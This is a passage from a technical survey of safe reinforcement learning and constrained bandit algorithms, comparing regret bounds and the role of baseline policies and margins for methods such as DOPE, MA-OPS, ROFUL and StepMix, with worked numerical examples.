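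The regret bound is looser still. DOPE's proof contains a term of order S⁴AH⁹/d² that doesn't grow with T, so it doesn't appear in the theorem. In the streaming problem this term is about 24 trillion. No policy can lose more than 10 units of reward in an episode, so the bound is uninformative for runs shorter than about 2.4 trillion episodes.

Baselines closer to the limit have a smaller d, which makes the bound worse, but they led to somewhat lower regret in the simulations. A less cautious baseline can earn more reward in each episode of the first phase. The difference in regret was modest, and Bura and colleagues conclude that the exact choice of baseline is not crucial.

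Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a modified three-state problem with 30 steps, in five runs of 200,000 episodes. DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm broke the limit. But the simulated learner cannot have used the theorem's penalty as written. One term of that penalty has a constant of 10,000, multiplied by H²S² and a squared logarithm. Even for an action taken in all 200,000 episodes, the penalty would be well over 100,000, and no policy would ever pass the safety test. The lack of violations is therefore evidence about a less cautious algorithm than the one the theorem covers.

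Bura and colleagues warn that a limit on expected cost may not be enough for a power grid, where even rare harmful states could trip the breakers.

### When there are too many states to count

A system with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states. No learner can visit them all, and the linear programs would be too large to solve. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to such systems by assuming that p known features describe each state and action. The next-state probabilities are weighted sums of these features, with unknown weights, while the rewards and costs are known. The learner can then use what it observes in one state to learn about others with similar features, and it measures its uncertainty much as a linear bandit algorithm does.

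Their algorithm scores each action instead of solving a linear program. The score is the sum of the action's optimistic reward, an exploration bonus and λ times its pessimistic safety value, and the algorithm plays actions with higher scores more often. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Before each episode, the learner runs a pessimistic safety test on the policy for the largest permitted λ and plays the baseline if that policy fails. If it passes, the learner tests λ = 0 and plays that policy if it passes too. Otherwise, the learner repeatedly halves the range between a λ that fails and one that passes, then plays the policy for the lowest λ found to pass.

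Kitamura and colleagues replace the fixed first phase with a rule that can send the learner back to the baseline at any time. They prove that the rule does so only when the learner is still uncertain about the baseline's safety. The learner gains information about the baseline whenever it plays it, so the number of such episodes is at most of order p³H⁴/d², times a logarithm of T. The leading term of regret is (1/d)√(p⁵H⁸T), and there are no violations, with high probability.

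Neither bound depends on the number of states. For a million states, four actions, ten steps and 20 features, the leading term is about 100 times smaller than DOPE's. For small problems it can be larger, because it has higher powers of p and H. The guarantee also requires the next-state probabilities to be weighted sums of the features; otherwise, the confidence set may not contain the true model. Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether regret has to include the factor 1/d, but Zuo and Stradi have since replaced this factor with 1/ρ in the leading term for rewards that may change arbitrarily.

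### Exploring before the reward is known

The first phases of OptPess-LP and DOPE leave most of the certified region unexplored, and the reward then determines where the learner goes. This is efficient for a single reward, but less useful for a system that will later have to perform several tasks or whose designers have not settled on a reward. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, give self-driving cars and mobile-phone networks as examples. Their algorithm, SWEET, has a longer first phase that explores the system within a safety limit and without any reward. It can then compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward it is given, without collecting more data.

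SWEET needs a number U(π) for each policy π that bounds how wrong the learned model can be about the policy's total reward, whatever the reward is. It knows the cost of every action in every state, so only the transitions are uncertain. A policy's pessimistic cost is its cost under the learned model plus U(π). In the version for a finite list of states, the first phase runs as follows:

1. Play the baseline until its pessimistic cost is at least d/2 below the limit.
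2. From then on, play the certified policy with the largest U, and update the model after each episode.
3. Stop when no certified policy has a U above a chosen threshold.

The later task may involve policies that were never in the certified set, and the model has to be accurate for those too. To show that it is, Huang and colleagues consider a mixture that plays any given policy, however unsafe, with a small probability γ and the baseline otherwise. If γ is small enough, the mixture is certified, so its U is below the threshold at the end of the first phase. They construct U so that the mixture's U is at least γ times the risky policy's U. The risky policy's U is therefore at most the threshold divided by γ, and a low enough threshold makes the model accurate for every policy. Like the other mixtures, this one is allowed only because the limit applies to expected cost.

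Huang and colleagues scale rewards and costs so that an episode's total is at most 1. To come within ε of the best reward, the first phase needs at most about

(HS²A/ρ²)(1/ε² + 1/d²)

episodes, up to logarithms, if the later task has no safety limit of its own. The best known figure for exploration without a limit is HS²A/ε². The dependence on states, actions, steps and accuracy is thus the same, and this is the sense in which safety adds "nearly no" samples. The baseline margin matters little when high accuracy is required: with ε = 0.01 and d = 0.1, the second term adds only 1%.

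However, the factor 1/ρ² can greatly increase the bound. If the safest policy is 0.5 below the limit, the bound is four times as large as without a limit. If it is only 0.1 below, the bound is a hundred times as large. A later task with its own limit adds a similar factor, based on the largest margin under that limit.

For a single reward that the learner observes from the start, DOPE has the better regret guarantee. A reward-free phase of n episodes leaves an error of order 1/√n in every later episode, so the best split of episodes between the two phases gives regret of order T^(2/3), as in the linear bandits with an unknown safety gap. DOPE achieves regret of order √T because it keeps learning in the second phase about the states and actions it visits while pursuing reward.

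## Using the first phase to find a policy with more margin

OptPess-LP and DOPE+ rely on the same baseline for the whole run, and the leading terms of their regret bounds are proportional to 1/d. If a much safer policy exists, the learner can use the first phase to find it and then rely on it instead. Zuo and Stradi do this with MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), which they published in October 2026. It builds on S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search), which Stradi and colleagues designed for a learner with a known baseline. Both algorithms allow rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes but assume that costs follow a fixed, unknown distribution. Regret is measured against the best single safe policy in hindsight.

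### Mixing a trial policy with the baseline

Before each episode, S-OPS picks a trial policy that looks good on reward. This policy only has to respect the limit under the most favourable costs in the confidence set, so it may in fact be unsafe. S-OPS then computes w, an upper bound on the trial policy's expected cost under every model in the confidence set. If w is above the limit τ, the learner tosses a weighted coin. It plays the baseline, whose cost is c₀, with probability

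λ = (w − τ) / (w − c₀)

and the trial policy otherwise. Whichever policy the coin selects runs for the whole episode.

Suppose the limit is 1, the baseline has a cost of 0.8 and the trial policy's cost could be as high as 1.5. Then λ = 0.5/0.7 = 5/7, and the expected cost before the toss is at most 5/7 × 0.8 + 2/7 × 1.5 = 1. With several limits, S-OPS computes λ for each one that the trial policy might break and uses the largest.

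In the first episode, w is the highest cost an episode can have, so the learner runs the baseline most often at the start. Each trial adds data, which brings w closer to the true cost. Once w is at or below the limit, the learner can run the trial policy every time.

### Why a thin margin is expensive

The learner plays the baseline (w − τ)/d times on average for each episode of the trial policy. In the example, this is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 times. If the baseline's cost were 0.98 instead of 0.8, the learner would have to play it 25 times per trial episode.

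More data reduce this burden but may never remove it, because the best safe policy often lies exactly on the limit, and its worst-case cost then stays slightly above the limit however long the run. For example, in a one-step problem with three actions, two million episodes and δ = 0.01, the confidence width in S-OPS is still about 0.009 after a million trials of an action that costs exactly the limit. The learner would then continue to play the baseline nearly half the time if the baseline margin were 0.01, and about 7% of the time if it were 0.125.

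Stradi and colleagues proved a regret bound for S-OPS of order √T/min(d, d²). Zuo and Stradi improved this to √T/d with the same mixing rule and a better proof. Rearranging the rule gives

λd = (1 − λ)(w − τ).

The right-hand side is the possible excess over the limit, weighted by the probability that the trial policy runs. The learner collects data on the trial policy only when it runs, and those data reduce the excess. Over the whole run, the weighted excesses add up to order √T, so the baseline runs on the order of √T/d times. The original proof added up the excesses without these weights. It then had to allow for trial policies that run with probability as low as d/H in episodes of H steps, which introduced a second factor of 1/d.

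### The limit holds only before the coin lands

If the coin selects the trial policy, the learner runs it for a whole episode at an expected cost of up to 1.5. If its true cost is 1.5, two episodes in seven would break the limit of 1. Stradi and colleagues object to limits that let good episodes cancel out bad ones, but their own rule lets a hypothetical baseline episode cancel out a real trial episode, and the two kinds of cancelling differ little for anyone harmed in that trial.

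The error probability δ does not cover this risk because it concerns the choice of policies, not the cost of any single run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this distinction for a similar guarantee.

An acceptable average cost can hide episodes with very high costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes and 100 in ten others. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25. The paper also tests five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, where the worst tenth of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget on average. In eight of the nine results, the mean cost was also over the budget, so checking the mean would have exposed the problem. The exception was CPO, which had a mean cost of 19 but averaged 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. None of the five algorithms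 uses the coin toss, so these results don't show how far episodes under S-OPS might exceed the budget.

The main argument for the coin is that some problems cannot be explored without it. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that when actions are unrelated, playing the safe one provides no information about the others. The learner cannot move a short distance towards an unrelated action, as it can with a fan speed, so it can learn about that action only by playing it. A limit on each action played would therefore rule out exploration, while a limit on the average over the learner's own random choices permits it.

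Randomness has its own disadvantages. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random or runs out of fuel. The paper shows how to compute nearly optimal policies without randomness, but a learner that does not yet know its costs may need randomness to explore.

The coin toss is acceptable when one episode does little harm and the operator cares about the total over many, as with electricity use or opt-outs from an app's notifications. The first trial policy could have the highest possible cost, so the operator must be able to tolerate an occasional episode of that kind. This rules out most uses in which one bad episode can injure someone or destroy equipment. MA-OPS uses the same mixing rule and has the same weakness.

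### How MA-OPS finds a larger margin

MA-OPS first looks for a policy with at least half the largest margin ρ, without knowing ρ. The search works as follows.

1. Use the mixing rule to run either the baseline or the current candidate for one episode. The first candidate chooses its actions uniformly at random. If the coin selects the baseline, keep the same candidate and toss again before the next episode.
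2. After an episode with the candidate, update the confidence set.
3. Search optimistically for the policy with the largest margin, using the lowest plausible costs and the most favourable plausible transition probabilities. This policy is the new candidate. Its optimistic margin, ρ⁺, is at least ρ with high probability. If 2d ≥ ρ⁺, keep the original baseline and go to step 6.
4. Evaluate the candidate pessimistically, by computing its worst-case cost w. Its guaranteed margin is ρ⁻ = τ − w.
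5. If 2ρ⁻ ≥ ρ⁺, adopt the candidate as the new baseline, with w as the bound on its cost. Otherwise, return to step 1.
6. For the remaining episodes, run S-OPS with the chosen baseline to maximise reward.

Optimism about costs is safe in step 3 because it affects only which policy the learner considers and when the search ends, while the coin in step 1 depends on the pessimistic cost. If the learner underestimated ρ, it could stop too early, with a baseline that had far less than the largest margin.

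In an invented run, the limit is again 1, the original baseline costs 0.8 and the true value of ρ is 0.5:

| Stage | ρ⁺ | Candidate's worst-case cost | ρ⁻ | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 1.50 | −0.50 | Run the candidate in 29% of episodes |
| Later | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Run the candidate in every episode |
| End | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.34 | Adopt the candidate as the baseline |

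At the later stage, the candidate is known to be safe, but its guaranteed margin of 0.10 is less than half of 0.70. At the end, the guaranteed margin is 0.34, which is more than half of 0.64, so the search stops. A trial policy with a worst-case cost of 1.5 would now need 1.5 baseline episodes for each of its own, down from 2.5.

A stricter stopping rule would take much longer. If the learner required 90% of ρ⁺ instead of half, the proof's bound on the number of candidate episodes would be 25 times as large, and its bound on baseline episodes five times as large. In return, the margin could at most double.

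### How long the search takes and what it saves

Until the search stops, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are more than ρ/2 apart. The gap between them comes from uncertainty about costs and transitions. Over n candidate episodes, the gaps add up to more than nρ/2 but at most order √n. This limits n to order 1/ρ², and the sum of the gaps to order 1/ρ.

The learner must also play the baseline (w − τ)/d times, on average, for each candidate episode. Since w − τ is at most the gap, the total number of baseline episodes is of order 1/(dρ). With S states and A actions, the search takes at most on the order of H⁴S²A/(dρ) episodes, up to logarithmic factors. DOPE's bound for its first phase is H⁴S²A/d², so MA-OPS replaces one factor of 1/d with 1/ρ.

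After the search, S-OPS has a baseline with a known margin of at least ρ/2. Total regret is therefore of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability every episode meets the limit on expected cost. The original margin d now appears only in a term that does not grow with T.

Ignoring constants, for a million episodes with d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.125, the S-OPS bound √T/d is 100,000. The MA-OPS bound is 8,800, made up of 8,000 for optimising reward and 800 for the search.

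*Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same mixing idea to obtain worst-case regret of order √T/ρ for bandits, but its main analysis assumes the learner knows the strategy with the largest margin from the start. CV-OPS instead searches for a policy with at least half the largest margin, but it may break the limit while searching.

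### Why no safe learner can do better

Zuo and Stradi also prove a lower bound of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) for every algorithm that, with high probability, stays within the limit throughout. The bound applies when ρ is at most 1/8 and T is at least 1/(dρ). The proof uses one-step problems with three actions and a limit of 1/2. For each term, it compares two versions of the problem that the learner can't easily tell apart.

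The term √T/ρ comes from a high-reward action whose cost is very close to the limit of 1/2. The baseline has cost 1/2 − d and a safer action has cost 1/2 − ρ, but both earn 1/2 less per round than this third action. The third action's cost is exactly 1/2 in one world and 1/2 + ε in the other, where ε = 1/(8√T) is too small to detect reliably in T rounds. To stay within the limit in the second world, the learner must play the other two actions with a total probability of at least ε/(ε + ρ) in every round. Since it can't reliably tell the worlds apart, it will usually play them about as often in the first world, where they only reduce its reward. With T = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.125, it plays them in about one round in a thousand and loses about 500 in total reward.

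The term 1/(dρ) comes from a baseline that leaves little room to experiment. Here the baseline earns 1 less per round than either of the other two actions. One of these costs 1/2 − ρ and the other 1/2 + 2ρ, but the learner does not know which is which. Playing them equally often would break the limit, so the learner has to play the baseline most of the time. A policy that is safe in both worlds can give the two actions a combined probability of at most

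2d/(ρ + 2d),

which is about 14% for d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.125. When d is much smaller than ρ, this probability is of order d/ρ. Each observation of one of the two actions provides an amount of information of order ρ², so a round provides only order dρ on average. It takes of order 1/(dρ) rounds to find out which action is safe, and the learner loses most of the available reward in each of them. An earlier lower bound for bandits had a term in 1/d², which agrees with 1/(dρ) because its examples had d = ρ.

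The rewards are constant in both constructions, so the lower bound also applies to algorithms for fixed rewards, such as OptPess-LP and DOPE+. The upper and lower bounds depend on T, d and ρ in the same way, but their constants differ. With the margins above, the second construction guarantees a loss of only about 0.7, while the search term in the upper bound is 800.

### When the search is worthwhile

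The two bounds show that a poor baseline need not slow learning for the whole run. A safe search can limit the baseline's effect to a fixed amount of regret, and no safe learner can avoid regret of that order in the worst case. The bounds do not show that the search must be a separate phase. An algorithm that looked for a larger margin while optimising reward might achieve the same rate.

The search has the smaller regret bound only in long runs. A problem with as many states, actions and steps as the three-state circle has about 17 states, counting the same state at different steps separately. With the same margins and a million episodes, restoring the factors for problem size gives bounds of about 92 million for S-OPS and 290 million for MA-OPS. Both are far above 6 million, the most that any learner could lose in that many episodes. The MA-OPS bound drops below the S-OPS bound after about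 12 million episodes, and below the largest possible loss only after about 56 million. Actual regret may be much lower, but Zuo and Stradi report no experiments that measure it.

The search also ignores how much reward the new baseline earns. Under the mixing rule, the regret from baseline episodes is proportional to the reward lost per episode divided by the margin. Suppose the original baseline loses 0.1 per episode with a margin of 0.05, and the policy with the largest margin loses 0.9 with a margin of 0.3. The ratios are 2 and 3, so the original is the better choice, yet MA-OPS would keep looking for a replacement. Pacchiano and colleagues use a ratio of this kind in their regret bound for bandits. The bound of Genalti and colleagues has a term that shrinks when the baseline performs nearly as well as the best strategy. A learner can't know these ratios in advance if rewards may change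 arbitrarily, but an operator with a fixed and roughly known reward could check them before starting a search.

When d is small only because the operator has a loose bound on the baseline's cost, measuring the baseline directly is likely to be quicker than the search. If the baseline's true margin is close to ρ, on the order of 1/ρ² baseline episodes are enough to establish this, whereas the search may take 1/(dρ). MA-OPS would not detect the larger margin from its own baseline episodes because it does not use their cost data.

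The guarantee also requires the numbers of states and actions to be finite, and the search term grows with the cube of the number of states. The method of Kitamura and colleagues can handle far larger systems, but its regret bound still contains 1/d.

Finally, the costs must keep the same distribution throughout the run. Genalti and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues that no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation if rewards and costs can both change arbitrarily. In a cooling room, MA-OPS could cope with electricity prices that change every hour, but not with seasonal changes in how the room heats up.

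## Learning the safe set while optimising reward

MA-OPS searches for a better baseline before it optimises reward, but several other algorithms have no separate first phase. They optimise reward from the first round and use the data they collect to enlarge the certified safe set. The dose example shows how much this can save.

### Updating the dose after every patient

In the best two-phase plan for a million rounds, the clinic gave the baseline dose 15,900 times, then fixed a certified dose of 0.984, and lost about 23,300 units of benefit. Suppose it instead recalculates the certified dose after every patient and gives that dose to the next one. A measurement at dose x estimates the slope with a standard deviation of 0.5/x. All the measurements together have a standard error of 0.5/√I, where I is the sum of the squared doses so far. If the estimate equals the true slope of 1, the clinic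 adds two standard errors as before, and the next dose is

1/(1 + 1/√I),

or the baseline dose of 0.5 if that is higher.

| Round | Dose with updating | Regret so far with updating | Regret so far with two phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.889 | 20 | 50 |
| 15,900 | 0.992 | 260 | 7,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 2,000 | 23,300 |

Once the doses are close to 1, I is close to the number of rounds t, so round t loses about 1/√t and the whole run loses about 2√T. The clinic has no reason to stay at the baseline dose, because a dose near 1 gives four times as much information about the slope and loses almost no benefit.

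With five standard errors instead of two, enough to cover a million checks, the regret is about 5,000.

One practical advantage of a fixed certificate is that a regulator can inspect it once, before anyone uses it. A clinic that updates its certificate has to get approval for the rule that produces the doses instead.

With several unknowns, the learner also has to avoid settling on uninformative actions. The algorithms below do this in different ways.

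### Scaling an optimistic action back until it is safe

Suppose that zero is a safe action with zero cost and that the set of actions is *star-convex* around zero, meaning that whenever an action x is available, so is every point on the line segment between zero and x. A dial has this property because it can be turned partway, unlike a switch with two positions.

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, use this geometry in an algorithm called ROFUL. The reward and the cost are both weighted sums with unknown weights, and the learner observes a noisy value of each. In every round it does the following:

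1. Estimate both sets of weights from all the data so far.
2. List the actions that respect the limit under at least one model in the confidence set. With high probability, this optimistic set contains the whole safe set.
3. Within the optimistic set, find the action x̃ with the highest optimistic reward.
4. Play γx̃, where γ is the largest number up to 1 for which γx̃ is in the certified safe set.

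For example, if the limit is 1 and the cost of x̃ is between 0.9 and 1.3, x̃ is in the optimistic set but may be unsafe. The learner scales it by γ = 1/1.3, to 77% of its full size. Once the range has narrowed to between 0.95 and 1.05, the learner can play the same action at 95%.

The regret bound depends on how much reward this scaling gives up. Let w be the uncertainty about the cost of x̃, calculated from V as in Safe-LUCB. Because x̃ is in the optimistic set, its estimated cost is at most τ + βw, and its pessimistic cost is at most τ + 2βw. The learner can therefore use a γ of at least τ/(τ + 2βw), so the fraction it gives up satisfies

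1 − γ ≤ 2β(γw)/τ.

Safe-LUCB's analysis has nearly the same formula, but its w measures the uncertainty about the best safe action. The learner may never play that action, so the first phase has to reduce w in advance. In ROFUL, γw is the uncertainty about the action the learner plays. The learner loses little reward when γw is small, and when γw is large it loses some reward but also gains information about that action's direction.

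A standard result for linear bandits bounds the total uncertainty about the played actions at order √(pT), up to logarithmic factors. Since β is of order √p, total regret is of order p√T/τ. If we ignore the other factors, regret over a million rounds would be 1,000, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3).

DOPE instead chooses directly from the certified set and makes the reward bonus large enough to compensate for the actions that the set leaves out. Hutchinson and colleagues adapted this approach to their setting to compare it with ROFUL. The bonus has to cover the worst case from the start, whereas ROFUL's scaling factor depends on the data. They ran 30 simulations with limits between 0.25 and 1, and 30 with limits between 0.05 and 0.25. ROFUL had lower average regret with the looser limits. With the tighter limits, average regret was similar, but the fixed bonus gave more consistent results.

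ROFUL can do better when there are only a few directions to choose from. Suppose a clinic has ten drugs and gives each patient one of them, at any dose. If the best drug at its highest safe dose beats every other drug by at least g, ROFUL picks a wrong drug in about p²/(τg)² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. A clinic that knows g can work out when it has identified the best drug, then restart with that drug alone, which reduces the problem to the one-dimensional dose example. Regret is then of order p²/(τ²g) + √T/τ, so the number of dimensions no longer affects the term that grows with T.

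Hutchinson and colleagues also designed Safe-PE, an algorithm for this case that does not require g to be known. It eliminates poor directions in stages, and its regret is of order √(pT)/τ². In a simulation with ten directions, ROFUL had lower regret despite its weaker bound.

### Making the choice easier to compute

The optimistic set is generally not convex, so ROFUL's third step can be very hard to compute. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* replaces the search with a random draw. Its S-COLTS algorithm adds a random vector to the estimated reward weights and subtracts the same vector from the estimated cost weights of every limit. It then solves an ordinary linear program as if the altered weights were true, and moves the solution towards a known safe action until the result passes the pessimistic test. The random vector affects only which action the learner aims for, so an unlucky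 draw can't make the played action unsafe.

The main innovation is using one randomly drawn vector for the reward and all the limits. A draw that makes the best safe action look more rewarding also makes it look safer. In a constant fraction of rounds, that action is therefore safe in the altered problem, with a reward at least as high as its true reward. Separate draws for each limit would all have to be favourable at once, and existing analyses of such draws give regret bounds that grow exponentially with the number of limits.

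S-COLTS has regret of order

(1 + q/d)√(p³T),

where q is how much reward the safe action loses per round compared with the best one, and d is its margin. This is a factor of √p worse than the best bounds for optimistic methods. However, the practical versions of those methods also lose this factor, and they have to solve 2p harder problems in each round. With ten dimensions, that means 20 problems with curved constraints instead of one linear program.

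### Mixing with a known safe action

Scaling is impossible when the actions are unrelated, such as four different website layouts. The learner can still choose a random mixture of them if the limit applies to the mixture's expected cost. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) do this in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* with an algorithm called OPLB. In each round, OPLB plays the mixture with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic expected cost is within the limit.

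DOPE also chooses from the certified policies in this way, but it needs a first phase because its pessimistic test initially rejects even the baseline. OPLB avoids this by using the baseline's known cost directly and estimating the cost only in the remaining p − 1 directions. The baseline then always passes the test, as do mixtures of the baseline with a small weight on another policy.

OPLB multiplies the usual reward bonus by 1 + 2/d, where d is the baseline margin, to make up for the mixtures that pessimism excludes. With a margin of 0.2, the bonus is eleven times as large as in an ordinary bandit. Regret is of order p√T/d, or √(KT)/d for K unrelated actions. The calculation is simple for unrelated actions because some optimal mixture always contains at most two of them.

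If the baseline's cost is unknown, OPLB again needs a short first phase, in which it measures the margin much as OptPess-LP does. For d = 0.2 and T = 100,000, this phase takes about 4,600 to 18,400 rounds.

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that for K ≥ 4 and a long enough run, every algorithm has a regret of at least

max(√((K − 1)T)/27, 1/(6d²))

on some problem. The first part applies even without a safety limit. The second comes from an action that costs either d less than the limit or 2d more. The learner has to try it about 1/d² times to tell which, and each trial loses reward if the action turns out to be unsafe. The proof uses average rewards as high as 4, although the theorem restricts them to at most 1. The constant 1/6 is therefore unreliable, but the dependence on d survives rescaling.

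For four actions, a million rounds and d = 0.05, each part of the lower bound is about 65, while √(KT)/d is 40,000. Zuo and Stradi's later bounds for MA-OPS narrow this gap by replacing 1/d with 1/ρ in the part that grows with T.

OPLB guarantees that the mixture stays within the limit, but an action drawn from it may exceed the limit. The coin toss in S-OPS has the same weakness. ROFUL and S-COLTS keep every played action within the limit, so they are the better choice whenever the actions can be scaled.

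Neither scaling nor mixing works well if the learner can't measure costs. Safe-LUCB observes only losses and infers the cost μ·Bx from them. If B rotates actions by 90 degrees, playing (1, 0) reveals the first weight of μ, but the action's cost depends on the second. The learner could repeat this action forever without establishing that it is safe, so a first phase with varied actions remains useful. Pacchiano and colleagues note that their √T rate does not hold in Safe-LUCB's setting, except in special cases.

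### When the limit is a floor on reward

A learner can skip the first phase more easily if it only has to earn nearly as much as the baseline. This requirement guarantees that the optimum's safety gap is at least as large as the baseline margin. Once the learner's uncertainty is smaller than this margin, the safety constraint no longer restricts its choice.

Khezeli and Bitar rely on this in their algorithm, SEGE. It plays the *greedy* action, the one that would be best if the current estimate were right, when that action is certified to be above the floor and the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least c√t, for a chosen constant c. In all other rounds it explores by perturbing a safe action, as SO-PGD does, but it spreads this exploration over the whole run.

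This schedule balances the loss from exploring against the loss from estimation error in the greedy rounds. The learner needs about √T exploratory rounds to keep the eigenvalue at the required level. In the greedy rounds, the loss is proportional to the square of the estimation error, because Khezeli and Bitar assume that the available actions form an ellipsoid. On a circle of radius 1, for example, aiming 0.1 radians away from the best direction loses only 0.5% of the radius. The squared error is of order log t/√t, so the greedy losses add up to order √T log T. This argument fails for a set of actions with sharp corners, because the loss may not shrink as quickly.

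The SEGE simulation used a two-dimensional problem with a reward floor at 80% of the baseline's reward. With its settings, each exploratory round adds about 0.025 to the smallest eigenvalue, which has to reach 0.5√t by round t. If the greedy rounds add nothing, SEGE has to explore in about the first 400 rounds, then in about 10% of rounds near round 10,000 and 1% near round 1,000,000. SEGE therefore still has something like a short first phase of exploration, which tapers off.

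Khezeli and Bitar compared SEGE with a conservative bandit algorithm, which puts a floor on total reward rather than on the reward in each round. That algorithm had lower regret early on but fell below SEGE's per-round floor. SEGE's regret grew faster at first and then slowed.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to multi-step problems. Every episode's expected reward must stay above a floor, and d is how far the baseline's expected reward exceeds that floor. The algorithm, StepMix, computes an optimistic policy and builds candidates that follow the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy after that. The candidates range from the optimistic policy (h = 0) to the baseline (h = H). StepMix finds the smallest h for which a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's reward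 is above the floor, then mixes that candidate with the one that follows the baseline for one fewer step.

For example, take a three-step episode with a floor of 2.0:

| Steps that follow the baseline | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 1.4 |

The candidate with two baseline steps passes, and the one with a single baseline step does not. They differ only at the second step, where StepMix uses the optimistic policy with probability (2.2 − 2.0)/(2.2 − 1.9), or two thirds, and the baseline otherwise. This lowers the pessimistic reward to 2.0. If no candidate passes, StepMix plays the baseline for the whole episode. It therefore also begins with pure baseline play, but the length of this phase does not have to be set in advance.

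Up to logarithms, its regret is of order

√(H³SAT) + H³S²A + H³SAq(1/d² + S/d),

where q is now how much reward the baseline loses per episode. The first term is the best possible even without a safety limit, and the baseline affects only terms that don't grow with T. DOPE's bound multiplies √T by 1/d. The two algorithms solve different problems, though. DOPE allows any kind of cost, so the best safe policy may lie exactly on the limit, where pessimism keeps reducing reward throughout the run. StepMix's advantage comes from the guaranteed distance between the best policy and the floor.

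A lower bound from 2022 has a fixed term of H³SAq/(d(d + q)). StepMix's bound has q/d² in place of q/(d(d + q)), which is larger by a factor of 1 + q/d. This factor is close to 1 only if q is small compared with d, meaning that the baseline is good relative to its margin.

In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix approached the best policy without falling below the reward floor. In a smaller problem, all four algorithms tested started by playing the baseline. DOPE stopped playing it first but had much higher regret than StepMix, while OptPess-LP never stopped. This problem also had a reward floor, which StepMix was designed to handle, so the result is weak evidence of how it would compare with DOPE under other limits.

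### Where safe learning is impossible

Sridharan and Yoo put these methods into a common framework. One component estimates the costs, a second picks an action from the optimistic set, and a *mapping* turns that action into a certified one. ROFUL's scaling is one such mapping. The regret depends on an exchange rate:

reward lost by the mapping ÷ uncertainty about the cost of the action played.

If this ratio never exceeds a fixed number, the learner gives up reward only when it gains information. For linear costs, the total uncertainty about played actions is at most of order √T, so the total reward given up is also at most of order √T.

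The framework also covers SO-PGD's setting, where rewards change arbitrarily from round to round. With scaling as the mapping, regret is of order (p/τ)√T, up to logarithms, compared with SO-PGD's T^(2/3). This improvement requires the learner to know at the start that every action within a certain distance of zero is safe, whereas SO-PGD needs only one baseline with a positive margin. For most other kinds of cost, Sridharan and Yoo prove that a suitable algorithm exists but do not give one that is practical to run.

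The exchange rate can be infinite. This happens with linear costs when only the zero action is known to be safe, since playing it is as uninformative as running the cooling room's fans at full speed. More generally, Sridharan and Yoo show that safe learning fails when there is a set of safe actions with both of these properties:

- Even exact knowledge of the costs inside the set does not establish that any action outside it is safe.
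- Every action in the set earns at least some fixed amount less than the best safe action.

A learner that starts with such a set can never leave it, so its regret grows in proportion to T. To avoid this, the learner needs a larger initial safe set, better prior knowledge of the costs, or a weaker safety guarantee; a longer first phase would not help. For example, if only the total violation matters, the learner can play the optimistic action without first mapping the safe set, and the total violation is of order √T for linear costs.

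For a finite list of actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two plausible models differ by at least a minimum amount on one or more of the initially safe actions. The learner plays the action with the most uncertain cost until only one model remains and then optimises reward, so their general method reverts to two separate phases.

### Controlling a system while learning how it responds

In the bandit problems above, an action has no effect on later rounds. Control problems are harder because the state carries over. In the simplest version, the state is a single number, such as the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and

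next state = a × state + b × control + noise.

The learner does not know a and b. It tries to keep a weighted sum of the squared states and squared controls small while keeping the state within safe bounds. Engineers call this constrained linear-quadratic control.

*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm with regret of order T^(2/3) for multidimensional systems with limits on both states and controls. The algorithm improves its controller during a single uninterrupted run. Switching between two controllers can break the limits even if each is safe alone, because the state still reflects what the old controller did. The algorithm therefore switches gradually and leaves a little extra margin.

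Later papers also attribute T^(2/3) regret to a 2019 method by Dean and colleagues. But Li, Das and colleagues describe it as an offline method that does not improve the controller until learning ends, which makes it closer to a separate first phase.

Both papers measure regret against the best safe *linear* controller, which sets the control to −K times the state for some fixed K. Under such a controller, the expected next state is (a − bK) × state, so the learner can estimate a − bK from the data, but not a and b separately. Repeated baseline play has the same identifiability problem. The usual remedy is to add random disturbances to the control, but these make the state harder to keep near its target.

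Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, found that the safety limit can supply the missing variation. Suppose a = b = 1 and K = 0.5, and the expected next state must stay between −1 and 1. At a state of 1, the controller applies −0.5, and the expected next state is 0.5. This gives the learner one equation:

a − 0.5b = 0.5.

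Now a large disturbance pushes the state to 3. The linear rule would apply −1.5, which leads to an expected state of 1.5 and breaks the limit. It would also give the learner nothing new, because 3a − 1.5b = 1.5 is the first equation multiplied by three. To stay safe, the controller has to apply −2 instead. The result is a different equation,

3a − 2b = 1,

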